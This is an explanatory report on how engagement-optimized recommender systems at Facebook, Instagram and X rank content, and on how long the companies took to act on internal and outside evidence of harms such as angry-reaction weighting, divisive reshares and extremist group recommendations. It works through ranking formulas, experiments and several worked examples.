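# How long platforms took to notice and correct harms from engagement optimization

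## How engagement ranking works and how a response lag is measured

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos, groups or accounts each user of a platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all run one, and all rely on engagement optimization, which means ranking items to maximize behaviour the company can measure, such as clicks, comments, watch time or return visits. Employees, researchers, parents and regulators have linked this method to several harms, including the spread of false and hateful posts and damage to the mental health of some teenagers.

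Evidence of such harms often existed for years before a company changed its system. It might be in an employee's memo, an internal experiment, a user survey, a test by outside researchers or a court file. Any of these is a monitoring signal, meaning a source of evidence that could show the company its system is doing harm. The response lag is the time from the first documented signal to a change meant to reduce the harm. Measuring it takes care because people can disagree about what counts as a fix, and their dates for when a company first knew can differ by years. The fix is also often a change to a formula that outsiders cannot see.

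### Ranking a feed

Social feeds once showed mostly the newest posts first. By 2016 Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure that Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan repeats in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates Instagram's and Twitter's switch to ranking by predicted engagement to the same year. That paper came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms and is probably the fullest public account of how companies set and test these systems.

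Each time someone opens Facebook, the software first gathers posts it could show, which Facebook (2021) put at more than 1,000 per user per day on average. A light model cuts these to about 500, heavier models predict what the viewer would do with each one, and a last pass mixes the content types so that the viewer does not get one video after another. X works in much the same way. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts per request, from both accounts the viewer follows and strangers, and predicts 15 kinds of action.

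The predictions come from records of past behaviour. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reduces the method to one question: how did people similar to this user engage with posts similar to this one? The answer is a row of probabilities for every post, and the software has to turn each row into a single number. Facebook's formula, in simplified notation, is

S = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + … + wk·pk

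S is the ranking score. Each p is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a certain action on this post (like it, comment on it, share it), and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Some terms are predicted durations instead of probabilities. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes the time a person will spend looking at a post among the main predictions.

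A machine-learning model predicts the probabilities (p), but people choose the weights (w), which takes a good deal of judgment. In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. As X's engineers explained in a comment they added to the code, these weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. Some readers had wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be very large to have a noticeable effect on the score.

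Here are two posts with X's August weights and invented probabilities:

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Report (−234) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.128 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.213 |

The insult ranks higher than the photo, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. With the same posts and prediction models, lowering the reply weight from 5 to 1 makes the photo rank higher, with a score of 0.088 to the insult's 0.053.

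After computing the weighted sum, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and it lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. But the weighted sum is the core of the ranking, and a weight is easy to change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows the code releases, reports that X changed its weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, in four steps. When a harm can be corrected by changing a weight, engineering work probably explains little of a delay that lasts years.

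Outsiders can seldom see such changes as they happen. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 code release, all set to zero because the company kept the working values elsewhere. Twitter's first code release, in 2023, also omitted the working values. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter adjusted the weights too often to store them with the code and had to publish them separately. The public learned Facebook's weights for reactions, comments and reshares from leaked documents.

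### Why companies chose engagement

Companies want revenue and users who come back. Narayanan argues that neither goal helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace that small choice to its effect a year later. Engagement can be scored immediately for every post in the feed, and the data is plentiful. YouTube had thumbs-up buttons and surveys in 2016, but its researchers trained the recommender on what people watched because they had orders of magnitude more of that data. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that session length, engagement and return visits represent attention that companies can sell to advertisers.

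Ranked feeds increased use of the platforms, by the companies' own measures. Cunningham and colleagues collected the experiments in which platforms gave some users a mostly chronological feed. In 2020, this reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than those with ranked feeds. The ranked feeds also took account of quality and many other factors, so predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, but these figures help explain why the companies kept ranking.

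Engagement is only a proxy for what users value. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that anger them, which the ranking counts as interest.

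### A/B tests and holdouts

Companies decide most changes to a feed by experiment. In an A/B test, they give randomly chosen users a changed product and compare them with the rest. A test before a launch typically runs for one or two weeks, and the team looks at clicks, posts viewed and perhaps some measure of quality. To detect slow effects, companies use a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version for months or years. Cunningham and colleagues report that teams usually set holdout goals for periods of 6 to 12 months.

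Short and long tests of the same ranking change can give opposite results. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down things like clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with views up by around 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A team that had only the one-month results would have had a good case for dropping the quality terms.

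The Statement "the company maximizes engagement" is imprecise because a company can have different goals and metrics at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between company-wide goals, the goals teams pursue through holdouts, the metrics used to decide launches, and the terms in the ranking score. An executive can sincerely hold a goal about harmful content while teams keep deciding launches based on two weeks of clicks and visits.

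Even a long experiment can miss harms. A 10% effect on a tenth of users averages out to 1% across all users, and an analyst who checks only the average may dismiss it. Experiments with random assignment also rely on the assumption that one user's outcome does not depend on which version another user gets. Narayanan points out that collective harms break this assumption. If a ranking change makes political life worse, it does so for people in both groups. Comparing the groups will not reveal that harm however long the experiment runs, so the first sign of it has to come from outside the experiment.

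### Measuring the lag

The table lists the five stages of a response, with dates from an invented case in which a video app's recommender keeps showing sports-betting clips to children.

| Stage | What fixes the date | Invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First signal | The earliest dated record of this harm on this platform | March 2016: a moderator writes in a staff forum that betting clips fill the feeds of 14-year-olds |
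| Recognition | The evidence reaches someone with the power to change the ranking | September 2017: an analyst sends a study to the vice-president who runs the feed |
| Decision | The company commits to a change | January 2019: executives approve a filter for accounts of under-18s |
| Release | The change reaches users | May 2019 in the United States, November 2021 everywhere else |
| Proof | A comparison shows that the harm fell | August 2022: a holdout shows that children's views of betting clips have halved |

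Suppose also that a newspaper ran a story about the clips in June 2018. The lag, in months, then depends on who is counting:

| Clock starts at | Ends at the US release | Ends at the worldwide release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderator's post (March 2016) | 38 | 68 |
| Study reaches the vice-president (September 2017) | 20 | 50 |
| Newspaper story (June 2018) | 11 | 41 |

Without misstating any dates, a spokesperson could say that the company acted within 11 months, and a plaintiff's lawyer could say that it took more than five and a half years.

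The full lag starts with the earliest record of the specific harm on the specific platform, not with general unease about screens or algorithms. The recognition date should be reported alongside the date of that record, because the two can point to different failures. In the invented case, the warning took 18 months to reach anyone who could act on it. The vice-president and the executives then took 16 months to decide, the engineers took four months to ship the filter in one country, and the rest of the world waited another 30 months. Better channels for staff warnings would have shortened the first interval but not the last.

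A response lag ends when a change reaches users, rather than when the company announces it. A partial fix, which covers only some users, countries or content or which users must switch on themselves, is dated separately and ends the lag only for the people it covers. This matters most for optional settings. Meta staff found in 2021 that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. With uptake as low as 0.72%, an optional setting leaves the harm in place for nearly everyone, so ending the lag at its launch date would be misleading. If a company later withdraws a fix, the lag resumes.

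The response lag doesn't include the time it takes to prove that a change worked, partly because many cases never get that far. That proof still needs its own date, since a change can go live and accomplish little. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Washington Post's reporting on leaked documents, gives an example. Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50 to 90%. The average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion, and a billion-point post that loses 90% of its score still has 100 million. Small penalties can also have larger effects than expected. In a simulation by Narayanan, making people 10% less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, but making them 20% less likely cut its reach tenfold.

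Some harms have no end date because the company has not corrected them. Their lag is recorded as "at least" the time elapsed so far. Suppose a company fixes one harm after a year and another after two, while a third has gone uncorrected for eight years. Averaging only the two corrected cases gives 18 months and leaves out the longest lag. Recording the third as exactly eight years is better but still too low, because the harm remains uncorrected. Recording it as at least eight years gives a mean of at least three years and eight months. The median is two years however long the third case lasts. Statisticians call such cases right-censored, and they also occur in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end.

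The start date is also uncertain, because an older memo may emerge in a later lawsuit and the harm presumably began before anyone documented it.

### Limits of the record

Many of the internal dates for Facebook and Instagram come from leaks and lawsuits, especially the documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021. Neither source is a representative sample of how the company responds to warnings. An employee who leaks documents because managers ignored warnings will mostly leak documents about ignored warnings, and a problem that engineers fixed the same week leaves few documents and no one with a reason to sue. If staff raised 100 concerns and the company dealt with 90 of them within a month, the other ten could still account for almost everything the public reads. Long lags in these documents therefore show when particular people had particular evidence, but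 not how long the company typically took to respond.

Court filings add further selection, because lawyers quote what helps their client. For example, the figures on hidden like counts became public as a quotation in a case that Massachusetts brought against Meta in 2023. The contrast between 0.72% and 35% is so large that context is unlikely to reverse it. If the figures were closer, a reader would want to know the sample, the countries and the surrounding text, and the company holds the full study. Companies have voluntarily published little that would fill this gap. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company examined the effects of its own algorithms. Companies are also selective in what they publish. Facebook's 2021 account of its ranking explains that user surveys guide the weights but gives none of the weights.

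The end date of a lag can be as hard to establish as the start date. Narayanan found few leaked documents on Facebook's weights after the first half of 2020 and could not tell whether major updates followed. A company may have quietly corrected something that still looks uncorrected from outside, in which case "at least this long" overstates the lag. This is one reason to treat a company's dated announcement of a fix as evidence of the end date, even where its description of the benefits deserves some suspicion.

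Hindsight also makes a response lag harder to measure, because people now reread the early memos that turned out to be right without the wrong or ambiguous ones that the same people received. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score built on reactions, comments and reshares, which later became notorious for spreading divisive posts. But Cunningham and colleagues report that a company survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. Another test found a 0.5% rise in the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction. An executive who read those results alongside a worried memo would have found it harder to judge whether the ranking was harmful than the memo alone suggests, at least until further evidence supported the memo.

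## Staff warnings at Facebook about reactions, comments and group recommendations

Facebook employees began questioning the "meaningful social interactions" ranking before it launched and continued for years. Outsiders can follow the debate because Frances Haugen, a product manager, left the company in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal started a series on them that September. In October, Haugen was interviewed on CBS's 60 Minutes and testified before Congress, and 17 news organizations obtained copies that her lawyers had redacted for Congress. The documents include message-board threads, research memos and launch notes, on topics from ranking formulas to Instagram's research on teenagers. NPR (2021) listed among the main findings that rank-and-file staff had warned their leaders about the company's effects on society and politics. Harvard's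 Public Interest Tech Lab later received more than 800 of the documents, and anyone who registers has been able to search them since October 2023, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

Most of the dates for two of the disputes, one over emoji reactions and the other over comments and reshares, come from Haugen's papers. A third dispute, over group recommendations, starts with a 2016 presentation that the Journal reported a year before Haugen left Facebook.

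### Reaction weights

In February 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to the like button. Late in 2017, a team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count in the new ranking. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the team's method, based on an internal note of December 21, 2017. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also analysed experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in return. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noticed that the note didn't mention asking users what they thought of the posts and comments.

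Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a comment, message or reshare of some substance (about five different words were enough) 30. It then adjusted the total for the relationship between the two people, multiplying it by 0.3 if they were strangers. Facebook used this score to judge experiments as well as to shape the ranking, so a feed change that provoked more angry reactions would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

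One employee saw the problem straight away and asked on an internal message board whether a weight of five would give the feed more controversial than agreeable content, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of the Washington Post's reporting. The employee reasoned that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, but an invented headline about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and spread much further. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was already working against "engagement bait".

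The employee's point is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of reacting to it angrily. For post B the chances are 4% and 3%. If a like has a weight of 1, an angry reaction has a weight of w, and everything else about the posts is equal, the scores are

A = 0.10 + 0.01w

B = 0.04 + 0.03w

They tie when 0.02w = 0.06, which is at w = 3. Above that, B ranks first.

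| Weight of "angry" | When Facebook used it | Post A | Post B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Launch, early 2018 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| 4 | By December 2019 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| 3 | Never (the tie) | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 1.5 | 2020, until the autumn | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| 0 | From about October 1, 2020 | 0.100 | 0.040 |

For these two posts, cutting the weight from 5 to 4 leaves the order unchanged, cutting it to 1.5 reverses the order, and cutting it to zero only widens A's lead. A different pair could tie at a weight of 1, and then only the cut to zero would change their order.

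Evidence for the employee's guess came slowly. In April 2019 another employee wrote about collecting examples of politicians exploiting angry reactions, but people in the thread agreed that there wasn't much to show yet. A study in November 2019 found that angry, haha and wow reactions were more frequent on political posts with misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news than on other political posts, and more frequent on health misinformation than on other health posts. The following month a researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had told a user who wanted a dislike button to use the angry face, while the ranking gave that face four times the weight of a like in deciding whether to show the user more of the same. Another employee wrote that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

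In January 2020 Facebook decided to lower the weight of all the emoji reactions equally. When a researcher asked why "angry" had not been lowered more than the rest, a colleague answered that there were strong arguments on both sides and that people were cautious about valuing some emotions more than others. That concern was reasonable, since people also react angrily to news of a massacre or a corrupt official. By July the staff working on the formula wanted to give "angry" a weight of zero. Metz reports that they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. An internal post on September 15 announced that, around October 1, the weights would become 0 for "angry", 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sad", and 2 for "love" and "care".

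After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction, company data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their level of activity on Facebook had not changed. Nieman Lab concluded that there had been no trade-off. The same update was due to stop counting deleted and single-character comments, and it changed the weights of the other reactions, so the cut to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement. But the finding on activity is harder to dismiss, because a loss of activity might have justified waiting to make the change.

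A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the press coverage because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which gave "love" far more influence over what spread. That is true of the feed as a whole, and it probably helps explain why activity held up when Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero. But it doesn't address the employees' concern, which was about the posts where angry reactions were concentrated. In the example, Post B ranks first although only 3% of viewers would react to it angrily.

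Almost three years passed between the first question and the zero weight. The longest stage was the wait for evidence, at about two years. After the November 2019 study, the decision took ten months and the release about two weeks. Facebook had been recording reactions since 2016, and the study compared how often each one appeared on different kinds of posts, so the two-year wait was probably due to priorities rather than difficulty. If the cut to 1.5 counts as the fix, the whole lag was a little over two years.

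Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so it could reduce that content's distribution. Another spokeswoman told CNN that Facebook continually refines the formula in response to research and user feedback. The sequence of cuts supports that claim but also shows that the refining could be slow.

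### The 2018 change and the fixes staff proposed

The reaction weights were one part of a larger redesign. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, said the redesign was meant to help people connect more and consume less media in isolation. Zuckerberg presented it as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on Facebook. Staff also discussed a commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found memos in which staff noted that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

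The change mostly worked by the company's measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, in most cases, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent went down, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant ones.

The complaints were about posts from publishers and politicians. In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had dropped. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make more of it. His example was a list of things that white people supposedly say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed for the list or argued about race. Meanwhile,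 the company's videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience.

BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a motive to complain regardless of how Facebook ranked posts. A Facebook researcher looked into his complaint in November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. After checking 13 other popular publishers and websites, the researcher found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This was only a correlation, and controversial stories would attract clicks and arguments under almost any ranking, but it did establish that publishers could profit from hostility. The researcher compared Facebook's approach to feeding users fast food, and warned that some publishers would choose money over their audience's interests.

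Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents were the surest way to get engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These accounts are hard to dismiss because parties in several countries independently agreed on what had changed and when. Still, a party may well prefer to blame a formula for its own attacks, and Spain was then in a bitter conflict over Catalan independence. An ordinary A/B test would have missed a change in what parties posted, because a party publishes the same attacks to users in both groups.

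Facebook could adjust the formula quickly when usage suffered. In April 2018, three months after the change launched, staff found that it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. The first relevant change after the November 2018 memo on outrage came about a year and a half later.

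#### What leadership accepted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted them. Staff later focused on a term in the ranking score they called "downstream MSI" (for "meaningful social interactions"). It raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. A post could appear near the top of a viewer's feed even if it didn't interest them, because the software predicted an argument among the people it would reach next.

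Early tests showed that weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list the launch note among the documents they released in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Facebook was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". To be approved, a fix could not substantially lower MSI, the measure that staff were blaming for the problem.

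*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes an earlier compromise of this kind, over a 2017 proposal called "Sparing Sharing" to limit the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Under engagement ranking, someone who interacts with 1,500 posts has far more influence than someone who interacts with 15, and the most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. According to people who heard the discussion, Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but confirmed that he was concerned for publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg approved the proposal with its weighting cut by 80% and asked the team not to propose anything like it again.

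New ranking changes of this kind needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as from engineering managers. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, defended it as a check on engineers who might let their own politics influence the feed. Kaplan said it brought rigour to proposals that could have unintended consequences. Their argument has some merit, since a few engineers at Facebook could change what billions of people read about politics. But the process also let Facebook reject a change because of how it would look. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, cite an employee's post from August 2019 about a plan to favour news sources that users had rated as trustworthy. According to the employee, Facebook dropped the plan to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias. Facebook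 had earlier denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one party, and it declined to comment on the contradiction.

For civic and health posts, Facebook took about a year and a half from the November 2018 memo to make a partial fix. Recognizing the problem took almost no time, because Peretti had written directly to a senior official. The decision took the longest, roughly a year from the data scientist's proposal to the spring 2020 change. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures had come to outweigh the benefits. Hagey and Horwitz report no comparable change for other kinds of content by September 2021, so the lag there was at least two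 years and ten months.

Employees had complained that Facebook's ranking formula rewarded publishers and parties for making people angry, but the company's public defence addressed the broader accusation that it had caused political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo that staff received just before the 60 Minutes interview, the company noted that US polarization had been growing for decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people use it. These are good arguments against the broader accusation, but they do little to answer the employees' complaint. Facebook also made a small concession in the memo, acknowledging that the 2018 change had made users more likely to come across posts from relatives or old classmates with extreme views.

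### Group recommendations

Facebook groups are forums for people with a shared interest, and Facebook's software suggests groups to users. In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at the company, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. She attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools, mostly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

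The 64% figure is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through Facebook's recommendations. Some of these people would have found the groups anyway by searching or through friends. The figure also doesn't show that the software favoured extremist groups, because recommendations may have accounted for just as many joins to other groups, such as those about gardening. But Facebook could have stopped recommending groups that its own researcher classed as extremist without settling either question.

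What happened over the next three years is not very clear. A task force called Common Ground suggested recommending a wider range of groups, warned in 2018 that its ideas might reduce engagement, and later disbanded. In 2019 Facebook redesigned its app around groups, after what Zuckerberg described as six months of work to do so responsibly. In February 2020 Zuckerberg said the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarizing. When the Journal published the 64% figure that May, Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and fixed the recommendation problems, but it would not explain how it had dealt with Lee's findings.

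In August 2020, Facebook's data scientists told executives that about 70% of the 100 most active US civic groups, meaning groups about politics and related issues, were unfit to recommend because of problems such as hate, misinformation and bullying. *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021) quotes their presentation. One group of 58,000 members had enthusiastic calls for violence every day. The ten largest civic groups had 93 million views in a week.

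The category "non-recommendable" suggests that Facebook's claim to have fixed the problem was partly true, since by then it had standards for excluding groups from recommendations. But the groups could still grow through invitations. An administrator could send thousands a day, and Facebook put previews of a group's posts in the feeds of invitees who had not yet accepted. The data scientists wanted to slow this growth until staff could deal with the violations. The policy team was reluctant to act against prominent conservative groups, and managers asked how the restrictions would affect growth. Staff on the integrity team, which worked on harmful content, began sending executives daily examples of obvious violations that the existing systems had missed.

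By October 20 Facebook had stopped recommending civic groups in the United States, one of several temporary measures around the election. Even without any promotion from Facebook's algorithms, a group called "Stop the Steal" reached 361,000 members in less than a day in early November. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook made the halt on civic recommendations permanent. Guy Rosen, the vice president responsible for user safety, said that the new rules responded to changing threats and that anyone looking at groups several years earlier might not have seen the same behaviour. However, Lee had seen quite similar behaviour in German groups in 2016.

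#### A halt that did not hold

Zuckerberg testified to Congress in October 2020 that Facebook no longer recommended political groups, and the company repeated this on January 11, 2021. Eight days later, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported in *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) that the recommendations were continuing. The Markup pays a panel of Facebook users to share data from their feeds, and it found 12 political groups among the 100 groups that Facebook most often recommended to them.

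Facebook started an investigation the same day. According to work logs described in The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), most of the failure came from a design decision. The filter classed a group as civic based on its last seven days of content, so a campaign group whose members posted holiday photos for a week would drop off the list and become eligible for recommendation again. Employees measured a 12% churn in the list, which accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a recommendation for a political group. In some cases, updates to the list also took 24 to 48 hours to reach the servers and phones that displayed the suggestions. By January 25 an employee had marked the problem as mitigated. A Facebook spokesman said that only a small number of people had seen the groups and that the company had worked quickly once it knew.

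Two days later Zuckerberg told investors that the halt would be permanent, and on March 17 Facebook began extending it worldwide, according to NDTV's *Facebook To Stop Recommending Political, Social Groups To Users Globally* (2021). Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at more than five years in *Five years after its employees first raised alarms, Facebook finally faces reality*. That is correct only if Lee gave the presentation before mid-March 2016. The Journal gives only the year, so the lag until the worldwide halt began was between about four years and two months and five years and two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Facebook first decided to stop the recommendations, in autumn 2020, and the later steps took months. Facebook maintained that it had fixed part of the problem before 2020. If so, the lag for that part was shorter, but outsiders cannot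 tell by how much.

When The Markup checked again in June 2021, it found that the suggestions had come back after almost disappearing in the weeks following the January repair (*After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups*, 2021). Between February and June, just under a third of the 2,315 panelists received at least one, so for them the lag that began in 2016 had not yet ended. The Markup judged groups by their names, rules and descriptions as well as their posts, so its count would include some that Facebook's filter never treated as civic. But the list also included Michigan Republicans and Progressive Democrats of Nevada, which any filter for political groups ought to catch.

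## What company experiments detected and what they missed

Facebook, Instagram and Google all ran experiments that provided evidence on whether their products were making people worse off, and some of the results were fairly clear. A well-run experiment is harder for a manager to dismiss than a memo about a harmful ranking, which can be treated as one employee's opinion.

The usual short A/B test is a poor way to find harm. If a change makes people more anxious but keeps them scrolling, the team sees only the scrolling. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, list weaknesses of A/B testing at Google, including that it misses slow effects and that it is hard to find any metric that captures whether a product works well for people.

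A small test can also miss the collective harms that Narayanan described. Suppose a company tries a new ranking on 5% of its users, and the ranking makes them write twice as many insulting comments. These users and everyone else read the same comment threads, where insults have risen by only 5%. A survey about how hostile the site feels would show no difference between the two groups, but after a full launch everyone would read twice as many insults.

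### How engagement can rise while users become worse off

A company that wanted only to please its users could still misjudge what they want by measuring engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has impulsive and reflective preferences, and the reflective ones count as what the user really wants.

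Take someone watching short videos. Each video is worth v on average while the person is still interested, and time spent elsewhere is worth W per video. After each video, the interest continues with probability q. When it runs out, the person would like to leave, but with probability p each video triggers an impulse to watch one more. The model calls p "moreishness". The expected session length T and the expected net benefit S are

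T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the person wanted to watch, and the second covers the extra ones, which bring no benefit and each subtract W. If S would be negative, the person foresees this and doesn't open the app.

The table uses v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session (T) | Net benefit (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
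| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting videos | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| The most moreish feed the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of session length would show the same 60% rise for the interesting videos and the moreish ones, although the interesting videos raised the user's benefit from 5 to 8 and the moreish ones cut it to 2. If the company kept increasing moreishness because sessions kept getting longer, its feed would eventually be worth nothing to the user, and one more increase would make the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why heavy users sometimes announce that they are deleting their accounts.

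Engagement in this model means session length. The number of visitors can fall as sessions get longer, which gives the company a possible warning. Suppose half the users have something better to do, so their W is 1.5. They gain from visiting with the original feed but would lose 2 per visit with the moreish one (p = 0.75), so they stay away. The average session among the remaining visitors rises from 5 videos to 8, but average viewing across all users, including those who left, falls from 5 videos to 4. A team that looked only at active users would miss this decline.

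The model assumes that people foresee how a visit will go, and how well it applies to a real platform depends a good deal on that assumption. Someone who opens an app out of habit forty times a day probably doesn't foresee this. The model leaves out habit formation, so visits may be a less reliable warning than it implies. Maximizing engagement can still give users nearly the best feed available if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

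A company can find out which situation it is in by asking users. In the moreish case above, users would say they had wanted to watch five videos, and the logs would show eight. The three extra videos equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching whether users leave when the app proposes a break, because people whose interest has run out will tend to leave then. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, but a company needs much less data to check a ranking than to train one.

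### Hidden like counts

Instagram had both kinds of data when it tested hiding like counts. In November 2019, Instagram and its owner Facebook announced an experiment called Project Daisy, in which viewers could no longer see how many likes a post had, though its author still could. They wanted to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and reduce negative social comparison. Internal documents also mention improving the company's reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center based on Haugen's documents, gives the commercial results:

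| Measure | Instagram | Facebook (Australia only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |
| Share of feed ads that people clicked | −0.61% (±0.32) | −0.20% (±0.27) |

On these figures, Instagram would lose about $10 million per $1 billion of revenue, though the loss could be from $1 million to $19 million. Engagement also fell, both among teenagers and overall.

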